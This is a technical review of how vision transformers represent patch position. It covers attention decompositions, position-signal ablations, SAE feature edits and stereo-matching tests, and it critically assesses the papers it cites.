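| Query part | Key part | Contribution to the score | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Content | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 144 |
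| Content | Position | 2 × 3 × (−1) = −6 | 36 |
| Position | Content | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 16 |
| Position | Position | 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2 | 4 |

The contributions add up to 8. The paper measures the size of each kind of contribution by its energy, which is based on the squared values. The content-content term accounts for 72% of the energy here, the two mixed terms together for 26%, and the position-position term for 2%.

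The study applies this method to the supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B, and also compares the two models' position parts. In both models, the content-content terms have the most energy, followed by the content-position terms. Together they account for most of the total, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 has more energy in the content-position terms than the supervised model at every layer, and it spreads its energy over more modes.

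A content-position mode can connect a kind of object part with a region of the image. Other modes are purely positional, with patterns such as a left-to-right gradient or a wave across the grid. The paper shows examples of these from both early and late blocks of DINOv2, so some of the model's deep heads still compare locations directly, even though content dominates overall.

If a mode's query direction u and key direction v point the same way, tokens that are alike along this direction attend to each other. If they are perpendicular, the head can connect one kind of token with another, such as an ear with a snout. In both models, the two directions of the strong modes are fairly aligned in early layers and close to perpendicular in deep ones. The supervised ViT also has many modes with opposed directions, while DINOv2 has fewer.

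In a rotary model such as DINOv3, the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so the combined matrix differs for each offset between patches. A single decomposition of W would miss this effect of position, so the method would need changes before its energy shares for DINOv3 could be compared with those for DINOv2.

### Specialised heads or specialised modes

The same paper examines whether individual heads specialise in content or position. It plots every mode in a triangle whose corners stand for content, position and the global mean. Most modes lie near a corner, and the separation is slightly clearer in DINOv2. The main text concludes that whole heads also specialise, and that researchers can therefore study them one at a time.

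The evidence is stronger for specialised modes than for specialised heads. The paper's appendix reports that fine specialisation appears more in single modes than in whole heads, and that different modes within one head often support different kinds of interaction. For example, a head could combine a mode that compares fur with fur and another that favours the row above. Calling it a "content head" or a "position head" would then leave out one of the two modes.

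According to the appendix, the energies for each kind of interaction are divided by their total over all the modes in a head. If the triangles use these scaled values, as the description suggests, a mode near the position corner has a large share of its head's positional energy, but that energy could still be small compared with the mode's content energy. Comparing how positional different heads are would require the unscaled energies, because the scaled values for each kind of interaction add up to one in every head.

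### Energy and causal importance

A kind of interaction can have a large share of the energy even if the model doesn't depend on it. Squaring removes the signs, so two large terms that cancel each other still count as large. Also, a term whose key side is the global mean adds the same amount to a query's score for every patch. The softmax output doesn't change when all the scores shift equally, so such a term has no effect on how attention is divided between patches, however much energy it has.

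A small positional term can have a large effect on attention when many patches have nearly the same content score. In a photograph of clear sky, for example, a slight preference for the patch above could determine where the head attends. The energy also describes only the attention scores. The decomposition leaves out the value and output matrices, which help determine the head's output, and later layers may not use that output.

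Testing importance requires changing the attention itself, as Doshi and colleagues did when they restricted which patches could attend to each other in DINOv2. A comparable test here would remove only the position-position part of the scores and measure how much the model's output changes. The control would remove a random part of the scores with the same energy.

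## Training the same model with different position signals

To isolate the effect of the position signal, Mannes trained five versions of a ViT-S, a small vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, from scratch. Each version was trained for 60 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The main results are averages over four runs.

Of the five versions, one had learned position embeddings, one sinusoidal, one rotary, and a fourth had no position signal. The fifth had position embeddings, but Mannes shuffled the patches differently in every training batch while keeping the embeddings in order. The embedding that accompanied the top-left patch in one batch could accompany any other patch in the next, so it carried no information about location.

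*Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) reports a similar comparison on the same dataset, with DINOv3's architecture and 130 epochs of training. The table gives classification accuracy in both studies.

| Position signal | Mannes, ViT-S | *Active Spatial Guidance*, ViT-S | *Active Spatial Guidance*, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 69.0% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7% | – | – |
| Learned | 64.1% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
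| None | 56.8% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| Embeddings with shuffled patches | 56.0% | – | – |

Both studies rank rotary embeddings first, learned embeddings second and no position signal last, but they differ on the size of the benefit. Learned embeddings add 7 points in Mannes's models but less than 3 in the others, close to the gain in the original ViT ablation. How much a classifier benefits from position signals evidently depends on the rest of the training recipe.

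### How SSDC works

Accuracy doesn't show how a network arranges its patch tokens, so Mannes also measured SSDC. This is the Spearman rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two patch tokens and their distance on the grid (rows apart plus columns apart), calculated over all pairs of tokens. Because it compares ranks, only the order of the values matters.

A 2×2 grid has six pairs. In this example, the four pairs of direct neighbours are more similar than the two diagonal pairs. Pairs at the same distance share an average rank.

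| Pair | Distance | Closeness rank | Similarity | Similarity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, top right | 1 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Top left, bottom left | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Top right, bottom right | 1 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Bottom left, bottom right | 1 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Top left, bottom right | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Top right, bottom left | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.83. It is below 1 only because so many distances tie, and on a 14×14 grid the maximum is above 0.99. If the top-left and bottom-right patches both showed fur, raising their similarity from 0.2 to 0.7, that change alone would lower SSDC to zero.

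Even untrained models have an SSDC of around 0.6 on ordinary images, so Mannes relies on how SSDC changes with depth and in response to interventions. A model with a low SSDC could still have a distinct code for every cell.

SSDC also becomes less sensitive on larger images. Mannes and colleagues found that at 320×320 pixels, SSDC at the last block fell by about a third in three models trained at 224×224, while their accuracy barely changed. At the same image size, they separately disabled the rotations of two attention heads in a rotary ViT-B whose early rotations were already off. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points for one head and 3.1 points for the other, but SSDC fell by only 0.005 and 0.003.

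### Early peaks and gradual growth

On ordinary images, SSDC in the learned and sinusoidal versions rises sharply to a peak around layers 1 and 2, then declines or levels off. In the rotary version, it grows gradually with depth. It also grows gradually in the version without a position signal and in the one trained on shuffled patches, so these curves alone cannot be used to separate the effects of position and content.

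In the patch-shuffling test, the learned, sinusoidal and rotary versions keep much of their SSDC, with the same early peak or gradual growth. SSDC falls to nearly zero at every layer in the other two versions.

The version without a position signal was bound to collapse, because shuffling the patches only reorders its tokens. The result for the version trained on shuffled patches is more informative. Each of its tokens receives a distinct position vector, but training paired every vector equally often with content from every part of the image, so nothing pushed the vectors of neighbouring cells to become similar.

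Mannes and colleagues found a similar contrast between two larger pretrained classifiers with the same training recipe and about 84.6% accuracy each. On shuffled images, the model with learned embeddings has an SSDC of 0.57 at the input to the first block, peaks at 0.84 around blocks 5 and 6, and falls to 0.38 by the last block. The model with rotary embeddings starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.46. In both studies, additive signals produce structure from the input onwards, but this structure does not always peak in the first two layers.

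### Compressed and blurred images

Mannes then tested all five versions on damaged images. JPEG compression at quality 5 destroys fine texture and adds blocky artefacts but leaves the coarse layout. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 is milder. The table shows the fraction of its normal accuracy that each version lost, so 0.43 means a 43% drop from the original value.

| Position signal | Loss under JPEG | Loss under blur |
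|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Learned | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Embeddings with shuffled patches | 0.63 | 0.24 |

(The paper's main text gives a rounder figure of about 0.66 for the last two versions under JPEG compression.) Under JPEG compression, the rotary version still classifies about 48% of images correctly, the learned version about 36%, and the versions without a stable signal about 20%, so the gap isn't just a result of dividing by a lower starting accuracy.

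A plausible reason is that a network without position signals has to recognise objects from an unordered collection of patches, so it depends on the texture that compression removes. A network with a stable signal can also use the arrangement of coarse shapes and colours. The version trained on shuffled patches shows that extra vectors alone don't protect against compression.

Mannes concludes that having a stable position signal matters more than its form, but the form still makes a large difference. Under JPEG compression, the gap between rotary and learned embeddings is almost two-thirds the size of the gap between learned embeddings and no signal. The rotary version was also the most accurate on clean images, so its robustness could partly reflect better training overall. Comparing versions with equal accuracy on clean images would help separate the effect of the encoding from that of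 better training.

### Shrinking the position vectors

To link spatial structure with robustness, Mannes multiplied the position vectors of trained models by a factor α without retraining the models. Spatial structure here is measured by the rise in SSDC across the first block on shuffled images.

| α | Learned: SSDC rise | Learned: JPEG loss | Sinusoidal: SSDC rise | Sinusoidal: JPEG loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
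| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

As the vectors shrink, structure disappears and the JPEG loss grows, but this doesn't show that the first causes the second. Shrinking the vectors weakens the position signal for every purpose, including any that SSDC doesn't measure, and gives later layers inputs unlike those in training. Either effect could make the model fragile even if losing the structure did not.

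The sinusoidal results, which come from a single run, give a reason for doubt. When α falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the SSDC rise hardly changes, yet the JPEG loss grows from 0.44 to 0.51. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment does not separate spatial structure from signal strength. A better control would rearrange the vectors among the patches at full strength, as later experiments on pretrained models do.

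### Adding position at every layer

Rotary encoding supplies position in every attention layer, which raises the question of whether absolute embeddings would also work better that way. The original ViT ablation found no clear gain from adding them repeatedly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Position Embedding Needs an Independent Layer Normalization*, blame the way the network combines the two signals. The LayerNorm before attention multiplies each entry of a token by a learned factor. Because an ordinary ViT has already added position to content, both get the same factors. Their method gives each its own LayerNorm, so the input to attention in layer l becomes:

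LN_l(x_l) + LN′_l(p_l)

Here x_l is the token and p_l is a position vector passed from layer to layer. The network can then adjust the strength of the position signal separately at each layer.

Lee, Ham and Kim (2025), in *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling*, retrained this layer-wise design on ImageNet in three sizes of DeiT, a standard ViT classifier. It improved accuracy by 0.80 points in the smallest model and 0.30 in the largest. They also found that the design conflicts with global average pooling, in which the classifier uses the average of the patch tokens instead of a class token. Pooling raised the accuracy of an ordinary DeiT-Ti by 0.26 points but lowered that of the layer-wise version by 0.16.

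Lee and colleagues noticed that the position vectors oppose the token values more strongly in deeper layers, with the correlation between them going from −0.37 in layer 1 to −0.95 in layer 11. They propose that position vectors provide location in early layers and counterbalance the tokens in later ones. Nothing counterbalances the tokens after the last layer, so they add the position vectors once more before pooling. In their version of the layer-wise design, this step raises DeiT-Ti's accuracy from 73.17% to 73.51%, compared with 72.14% for the standard model. In a DeiT-Ti without layer-wise embeddings, the same step lowers accuracy from 72.40% to 72.14%.

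This last gain can't come from better spatial information, because pooling averages the added vectors over all patches into one vector that is the same for every image. The strong correlations in deep layers may also come partly from a component that all the position vectors share, which would act as a bias and carry no information about location. The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence that deep layers need more spatial information.

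### Red and green squares

*How to encode location in the Vision Transformer?* (Zhang, 2022), a master's thesis from TU Delft, used synthetic images containing one red and one green square, because photographs mix several kinds of location information. The models had a single transformer block and trained on 5,000 images, with ten runs per setting. The three tasks were to predict whether the green square was to the left or right of the red one, how far apart the squares were, and whether both were in the top or bottom half of the image. A harder variant of the last task changed the squares' colours at test time.

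| Position signal | Left or right | Distance (R²) | Top or bottom | Top or bottom, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | −0.01 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Relative | 99.9% | 0.84 | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| Learned absolute | 99.4% | 0.92 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Fixed sinusoidal | 99.8% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 57.0% |
| Learnable Fourier | 99.6% | 0.94 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

(The Fourier method computes each position vector from the patch's coordinates, using sines and cosines with learned frequencies followed by a small network.)

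Every position signal conveys relative location, but relative embeddings barely beat guessing when the task needs absolute location. Zhang concludes that relative embeddings cannot encode absolute location. That conclusion is too strong for deeper models, since trained rotary ViTs do derive a patch's row and column, largely from the edge of the image. A network with a single block has much less opportunity to do so.

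To check whether the models had just memorised every arrangement, Zhang trained a classifier on the difference between two position vectors. With learned embeddings taken from a model before training, the classifier performed at chance when identifying which vector belonged further left. After the model was trained on the left-or-right task, the classifier was almost always correct, but it was still at chance on which vector belonged higher. The embeddings had acquired the horizontal order that the task required, but not the vertical order. Sinusoidal vectors contain both orders from the start, which probably explains why models using them needed fewer examples than models with learned embeddings.

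The colour test exposed a weakness of the fixed signal. Learned embeddings split into two clusters during training, one for each half of the image. Fixed vectors can't reorganise like this, and Zhang argues that the model then relies on combinations of colour and position, which fail when the colours change. Sinusoidal vectors do contain the information needed to separate the halves, so the failure arises in training. Results also varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points), which suggests that some runs avoided the failure.

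On small photographic datasets, relative embeddings outperformed learned absolute embeddings when there were few images, but did worse when there were many. Sinusoidal embeddings with trainable frequencies gave the model a useful starting point that it could adjust during training. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a ViT-Base with these embeddings reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for learned embeddings.

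### Predicting location from content alone

The squares tasks are impossible without a position signal because their patches, unlike those of a photograph, don't fit together in any particular way. In *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*, Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022) removed the position signal from a ViT-B and trained it to predict which of 196 cells each patch of a photograph came from. The model did this almost perfectly on new ImageNet images.

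The network presumably matches edges and textures across patch borders and uses typical layouts, such as sky above ground, to orient the whole image. Zhai and colleagues made the task harder by letting tokens attend only to a random subset of patches. Accuracy fell as they hid more patches, but with three-quarters hidden, placing the patches at their predicted positions still produced recognisable pictures.

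The trained network had strongly local heads in layers 6, 10 and 11, but not in the early layers. A head can therefore attend to a patch's neighbours without any position signal, once earlier layers have identified which patches belong together.

This pretraining also makes a position signal less necessary afterwards. On ImageNet, a ViT-B trained only on labels reached 81.8% with absolute embeddings and 79.1% without. After position-prediction pretraining, the scores were 83.0% and 81.9%. The pretrained model without embeddings was trained for 400 epochs in total, compared with 300 for the purely supervised models. *Active Spatial Guidance* also supports this finding. Its models that received guidance about coordinates during training but no position signal at inference were more accurate than its models with rotary embeddings.

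These results strengthen the case for shuffling patches before probing for position, because a network can recover a patch's exact cell from an intact photograph even if it has never received a position signal. However, Zhai and colleagues trained their network specifically to do this, so a linear probe would probably recover much less location information from an ordinary classifier.

### A theorem about which patches belong together

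Learned position vectors start out random, yet after training, nearby patches tend to have similar vectors. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, prove that gradient descent produces this kind of structure in a simplified setting. Their images have D patches, divided into groups of C patches that are the same in every image. The data work as follows:

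1. Each image has a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. One randomly chosen group is the signal group. All its patches contain the feature y·w, where w is a fixed direction, plus noise.
3. In the other groups, each patch independently contains +w or −w with a small probability, and otherwise only noise.

The misleading features can outnumber the real ones. For example, an image labeled +1 might have 16 patches in four groups of four. The signal group has four +1s, and the other three groups have five −1s in total (two, two and one). The sum is 4 − 5 = −1, so a model that adds up all the patches gets the label wrong. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model of this kind, even with a different weight vector for each patch, misclassifies at least one image in eight.

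The simplified transformer has one layer and one head, and its attention doesn't depend on what the patches contain. The score between patches i and j is an entry of a matrix A, which stands for the dot products of their position vectors. For each patch, the model takes a weighted average of how strongly the patches match a learned direction v. It then raises this average to an odd power of at least 3, adds a small linear term, and sums over patches.

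The power makes grouping useful because it makes a complete group count for far more than scattered features. If patches attend evenly within their own group, the averages in the example are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.25. Their cubes are 1, −0.125, −0.125 and about −0.016, which add up to about 0.73, so the model gets the label right.

According to the theorem, with enough training examples, gradient descent from small random values very probably produces a model that classifies new images almost perfectly and in which the C largest entries in each patch's row of A correspond exactly to the patches in its own group. In the proof, v first grows towards w. The misleading features then stall progress, and the loss can fall further only if attention changes. Scores within groups grow faster than scores between groups, which lets v grow again.

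Jelassi and colleagues also construct a transformer that classifies equally well even though each patch's most similar position vectors all belong to other groups. The theorem therefore describes which solution training finds, rather than one that accurate classification requires. They also prove that if a new task has the same groups but a different feature, a model that keeps its learned attention needs a number of examples that grows only as a power of log D, while for a method without information about the groups, the number grows as a power of D.

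The assumptions are unrealistic for ordinary images, where neighbourhoods overlap and objects appear at any location and size. The proof also assumes that the entries of A are trained directly, instead of the position vectors, and that the query and key matrices are fixed. Content-free attention is a fairly mild restriction, since making a ViT-Tiny's attention depend only on position lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%.

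The structure must be present in the images as well as in the labels. Jelassi and colleagues trained a one-layer ViT on independent random patches labelled by a small convolutional network. The ViT learned to classify them well, but its position vectors did not reflect the groups that determined the labels.

The groups do not have to be made up of neighbours either. In another experiment, Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into small squares and rearranged them in the same way throughout the dataset. Two convolutional networks lost accuracy when the squares were small, but the ViT did equally well on the original and rearranged images. The similarities between its position vectors looked scattered, but the usual local pattern appeared when the researchers undid the rearrangement. Each vector keeps a consistent meaning under a fixed rearrangement, but not when the order is reshuffled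 for every batch, as in Mannes's experiment.

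## Editing position in models with absolute embeddings

Researchers edit the position information inside a trained model, leaving the image unchanged, to find out where the model stores position and which computations depend on it. Comparing separately trained models doesn't show either of these, though it does show what a position signal contributes over a whole training run. In a model with absolute embeddings, any position information after the input must be in the tokens. Mannes and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for this information in their four ViT-B/16 models with absolute embeddings, then edited what they found.

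### Row and column features

The researchers trained one SAE per model on the hidden states entering block 2, after the first two blocks. At that point, the supervised model's SSDC, a measure of how closely token similarity follows grid distance, has reached 93% of its peak on shuffled images. Ten blocks remain to observe the effects of an edit. Each SAE represents a token with 64 of its 3,840 features, and the reconstructions miss 11–14% of the variance.

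A screen then picks out the features linked to position:

1. For each of the 196 grid cells, shortlist the features that are more active there than elsewhere, averaged over many images.
2. Compute each feature's row selectivity, which is its mean activation in its most active row divided by its mean over the whole grid. Do the same for columns.
3. Keep the most row-selective and the most column-selective feature for that cell.

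A feature that is equally active everywhere has a selectivity of 1. One active evenly across two of the 14 rows scores 7, and one active in a single row scores 14. The screen's 392 choices mostly repeat the same features, so only 20 distinct features remain in the supervised model, 20 in AugReg, 18 in DINO and 24 in SAM (the classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimization).

The supervised model has ten row features and ten column features. Nine of the row features each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows, nine of the column features do the same for columns, and together these bands tile the grid in order. The remaining row feature and column feature cover only scattered cells. The bands stay in the same place across photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, even when the researchers shuffle the patches.

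The screen would miss some kinds of position feature. For example, a feature active along a diagonal would score about 1 for both rows and columns. But a feature for a single cell would score 14 on both and pass easily, so the bands are not simply a product of how the screen works.

Similar features appear in language models. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines an SAE trained on the input to GPT-2 small, which also uses learned absolute embeddings. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 features encode position, and most cover a range of positions. Neighbouring position vectors are very similar, and the SAE's training discourages near-duplicate features, so one feature covers several neighbouring positions. Chughtai and Lau expect the number of position features to change with the size of the dictionary. The count of about 20 in a ViT may therefore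 depend as much on the SAE as on the network.

In *Interpreting Vision Transformers via Residual Replacement Model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a supervised ViT. In early layers, they found features for particular rows, columns or single patches, which together cover the whole grid. Position features in deeper layers were more diffuse. They also traced the inputs to a layer-3 feature for the left side of objects, which include a broad position feature in layer 1 that depends on sharper ones in layer 0. These links are gradient-based estimates, and the method averages each feature over all the tokens in an image, so it cannot show how position passes from patch to patch.

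### Removing rows and columns

When Mannes and colleagues set all the position features to zero, SSDC at block 2 fell from 0.76 to 0.22 in the supervised model and to between −0.01 and 0.21 in the other models. In the supervised model, the exact-position probe scored 22.9% after this edit, compared with 99.7% for the unedited SAE reconstruction and 99.1% when they zeroed the same number of random features.

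Most features in the dictionary are active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, while the position features are active on 14–31%, so zeroing a random set changes very little. A second control therefore used random sets with firing rates and activation sizes similar to those of the position features. Zeroing these also left SSDC and the probe almost unchanged.

Removing eight features from the supervised model already lowers the probe's accuracy to 60.5%, but most of the fall in SSDC comes with the last few features. The probe has to predict the exact cell, so it loses precision as soon as some bands are missing. SSDC depends only on nearby patches being more alike than distant ones, and a few remaining bands can still ensure that.

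Row and column information can also be removed separately. Zeroing only the row features lowered a coordinate probe's R² for rows from 0.99 to between 0.14 and 0.52, depending on the model. In the supervised model, the typical row error grew from about a third of a row to nearly three rows. Zeroing only the column features lowered R² for columns from at least 0.97 to between 0.13 and 0.71. R² for the other axis always stayed at 0.92 or higher. Removing both sets at once gave almost the same two scores as removing each alone, so the sets act independently.

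### Does the classifier use these features?

To test whether the classifier relies on these features, the researchers measured ImageNet accuracy after several edits at block 2. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the original vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. With no edit, this restores the original network exactly, so any change in accuracy comes from the edited features. The test covers three models and excludes DINO, which has no classifier. The last two rows of the table show edits to the position embeddings themselves, before the first block.

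| Edit | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Position features swapped with the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Position features zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Position features swapped between patches of one image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Position embeddings set to zero | 24.9% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
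| Position embeddings permuted | 28.5% | 29.7% | 23.1% |

Zeroing the position features lowers performance by 14–19 points more than zeroing the matched random ones. Swapping features is a more informative test because it leaves them active at normal strengths. Replacing the position features with those from the same patch of another image lowers performance by at most 0.7 points, so any information they carry about their original image hardly matters. Swapping them between patches of one image lowers performance by 24–31 points more than the swap between images, because each patch then has features for the wrong place.

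The supervised model classified 54 of the first 64 validation images correctly. All 54 stayed correct after the swap between images, but only 35 did after the swap within an image. For example, one prediction changed from coffee pot to water jug, although no pixel had changed.

Wrong position features do more damage than missing ones in all three models, particularly in SAM. One likely reason is that the reconstruction error still contains information about the patch's true position, so after a swap the token carries two incompatible locations.

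The swap within an image lowers accuracy only about half as much as permuting the position embeddings at the input. Part of the difference must arise because the first two blocks have already run with correct positions before the swap. Position information outside the 20 or so features probably accounts for some of the rest.

### No recovery in later blocks

Later blocks do not restore the position information lost when the position features are removed. In the networks that ran on the edited SAE reconstruction, the exact-position probe never gained more than 1.5 points between block 2 and block 11, and SSDC stayed low. We would expect this if the network adds position once and then only carries it forward, because later layers would have no other source to rebuild it from.

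DINO is a partial exception. When the researchers added the reconstruction error back, its SSDC rose from 0.07 at block 2 to 0.22 at block 6, then fell again. The intact model reaches 0.86 at block 6, so the recovery is small, but it suggests that later layers can use some of the position information that the SAE misses.

### Tracing the structure to the first MLP

To find where the grid-like structure forms, Mannes and colleagues used activation patching, copying the output of one layer at a time from a normal run of the supervised model into a run with shuffled patches. Copying the output of the first block's MLP restored 80–83% of the SSDC that shuffling had removed at the final block. Copying the last attention layer's output restored nearly all of the lost accuracy but little of the structure.

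An MLP processes each token separately, so it can only transform the mixture of content and position already in that token, for instance by strengthening the position part.

The recovered structure comes mostly from position, as the geometry of this layer's output suggested. Outputs from a different photograph restore SSDC just as well, although they cut accuracy from 48.3% to 0.6%. The recovery with the dataset average is better evidence, because neighbouring patches in any single unshuffled photograph resemble each other, so image content could also contribute to the recovery.

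Layers other than the first MLP are also involved. The learned vectors of neighbouring cells are already similar when they enter the network, and on shuffled images the attention layer in block 1 raises SSDC by another 0.22. After block 3, attention lowers SSDC.

### Position information that the SAE misses

The SAE features account for most of the grid-like structure but not for all the position information that a probe can read. The table shows both measures at block 2 after the researchers zeroed the position features, with and without the reconstruction error. (These probes come from a separate run on fewer images, so the supervised model's score differs slightly from the 22.9% above.)

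| After zeroing the position features | Supervised | DINO | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-position probe, error left out | 16.6% | 5.9% | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Exact-position probe, error added back | 67.2% | 84.4% | 93.2% | 57.0% |
| SSDC, error left out | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| SSDC, error added back | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The error is a small part of each vector, yet it brings the probe back to 57–93%. A linear classifier can learn to amplify a weak but consistent pattern. SSDC is based on cosine similarity, which depends mainly on the larger components of each token, and the error changes these very little. The 20 features therefore hold only part of the model's position information, the part that makes neighbouring patches alike, and the classifier depends heavily on that part.

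### Unique labels without a grid

Permuting the position embeddings gives each cell the vector trained for another. In all four models, a probe can still identify nearly every cell at block 2 after this change, but SSDC falls to about zero. Classification accuracy drops from 81.2% to 28.5% in the supervised model and from 84.6% to 32.1% in DeiT-III, a stronger classifier.

Attention does not depend on the order of the tokens, so this edit is equivalent to putting the patches of every photograph in the same wrong order. We would therefore expect rearranging the patches to give the same 28.5% accuracy.

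The result shows that a trained classifier needs more than a readable label for each cell. But the permutation breaks every learned relation between vectors and places. For example, a head that attended one patch to the left would instead attend to patches all over the image. The result therefore does not show that the classifier needs neighbouring vectors to be similar.

Removing the embeddings is about as harmful and leaves the supervised model at 24.9% accuracy. Models trained without a position signal lose far less accuracy, since they can learn to rely on content from the start.

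### Stereo matching with shuffled embeddings

For some tasks, unique labels are enough even if they are in the wrong places. Shi and colleagues found such a case in a study of 14 encoders with absolute, relative and rotary signals. One of their tests uses 370 stereo pairs, which are images of the same scene from two side-by-side cameras. A point in the left image appears in the same row of the right image, shifted horizontally by an amount that depends on its distance from the cameras.

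To estimate this displacement, the researchers compare a token from the left image with every token in the same row of the right image. A softmax turns the similarities into weights, and the weighted average of the horizontal positions is the estimated position of the match. The table shows the average error in pixels for images 448 pixels wide. Data2Vec is a self-supervised model with relative position biases, and MLCD is an image encoder with rotary encoding.

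| Model | Signal | Intact | Removed | Shuffled alike in both views | Shuffled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Absolute | 12.6 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 65.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | Absolute | 11.0 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 65.7 |
| CLIP | Absolute | 21.4 | 53.8 | 19.2 | 66.8 |
| Segment Anything | Absolute | 19.7 | 47.1 | 9.6 | 58.1 |
| Data2Vec | Relative | 17.6 | 39.6 | 29.0 | 62.9 |
| DINOv3 | Rotary | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
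| MLCD | Rotary | 23.3 | 38.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

In every model here, shuffling positions separately in each view is worse than removing the position signal. In the models with absolute embeddings, this shuffling gives a cell in the left view the same position vector as an unrelated cell in the right view, which draws the match to the wrong place.

Shuffling the position embeddings the same way in both views lowers the error of all seven models with absolute embeddings in this comparison. Shi and colleagues conclude that matching depends mainly on whether the embeddings are consistent between views, not on whether they are spatially correct.

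This is partly because most of the true displacements in the test are smaller than one patch, so the right answer is usually the same cell or the one next to it. A unique label for each cell is enough to find it. Intact embeddings give neighbouring cells similar labels, which probably spreads the weights over several cells, while shuffled ones make the correct cell easier to distinguish. If a point had moved five patches between views, the same labels would favour the wrong cell. The experiment therefore shows that tokens carry a strong position label, but it gives little evidence about whether they can match points that have moved far.

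Removing Segment Anything's position embeddings more than doubles the error, but the true displacement is still among the five best matches for 57% of pixels, the same as before. The error grows because similar tokens elsewhere in the row shift the average away from the best matches.

### Why a shared shuffle ruins DINOv3

Shuffling the rotations in rotary encoding gives almost every pair of patches a false offset. A head that normally collects information from the patch on the left then collects it from unrelated parts of the image. Using the same shuffle in both views does not correct these offsets, and rotary encoding adds no fixed position vector to each token that could compensate.

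That explains why DINOv3 does badly with a shared shuffle, but not why it does as badly as with separate shuffles. If the two views were identical, a shared shuffle would produce identical tokens in both, and each patch would match itself perfectly. Stereo views are similar enough that some of this advantage should remain. It does in Data2Vec, which also adds nothing to its tokens. Its error is 29.0 with a shared shuffle and 62.9 with separate ones.

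In both rotary models, however, the two errors differ by less than 0.2 pixels. False rotations may amplify the small differences between the views, or the rotary shuffle may not have been shared, for instance because the code drew a new one for each view. The paper does not describe the shuffling procedure, so the rotary result needs replication before it can support a general contrast between the encodings.

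### Overlapping crops

Shi and colleagues also took two crops of the same photograph, shifted horizontally by one, two or three patches. Patches in the overlap contain the same pixels in both crops but have different column numbers. They compared the two output tokens for each shared patch by cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the crop made no difference. At an offset of three patches, the similarity was 0.53 for DINOv2 and 0.66 for DINOv3. Because the pixels match, they argue that the drop in similarity must come from mismatched position signals.

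But the surroundings also differ. On a 14-column grid, two crops offset by three columns share 11 columns, and each has three that the other lacks. Attention mixes information from the whole crop into every token, so the tokens for the shared patches could differ even if the network used no position signal.

To roughly estimate how much each cause contributes, the researchers then gave every shared patch the same position in both crops, without retraining the models. If mismatched positions were the only cause, similarity should return to 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap to 1 this closed at an offset of three.

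| Model | Signal | Original positions | Aligned positions | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Rotary | 0.66 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Supervised ViT | Absolute | 0.74 | 0.93 | 74% |
| CLIP | Absolute | 0.67 | 0.87 | 59% |
| DeiT | Absolute | 0.79 | 0.90 | 53% |
| MLCD | Rotary | 0.68 | 0.72 | 12% |
| DINOv2 | Absolute | 0.53 | 0.58 | 11% |
| SigLIP 2 | Absolute | 0.69 | 0.62 | None (it widened) |

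Position mismatch clearly matters in the supervised ViT and CLIP, but in DINOv2 nearly nine-tenths of the gap remains after alignment. SigLIP 2 improves at an offset of one but gets worse at two and three, although the paper describes the recovery as consistent across all models. The claim that the loss *must* come from position is therefore too strong.

DINOv3's recovery is puzzling for another reason. Rotary attention depends only on the offsets between patches, so adding three to every column number in one crop would change nothing. The shared patches have the same offsets from one another in both crops, but their surroundings differ, including each patch's distance to the edge of the crop, from which rotary models largely derive location.

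To raise the similarity to 0.96, the alignment must have changed the offsets between the shared columns and the others. The paper does not describe this step, but it may have wrapped the three extra columns around to the opposite side, which would put the edges in the same place in both crops. If so, the alignment also moved a strip of each affected image to the wrong side, and this could explain some of the gap that remains in other models.

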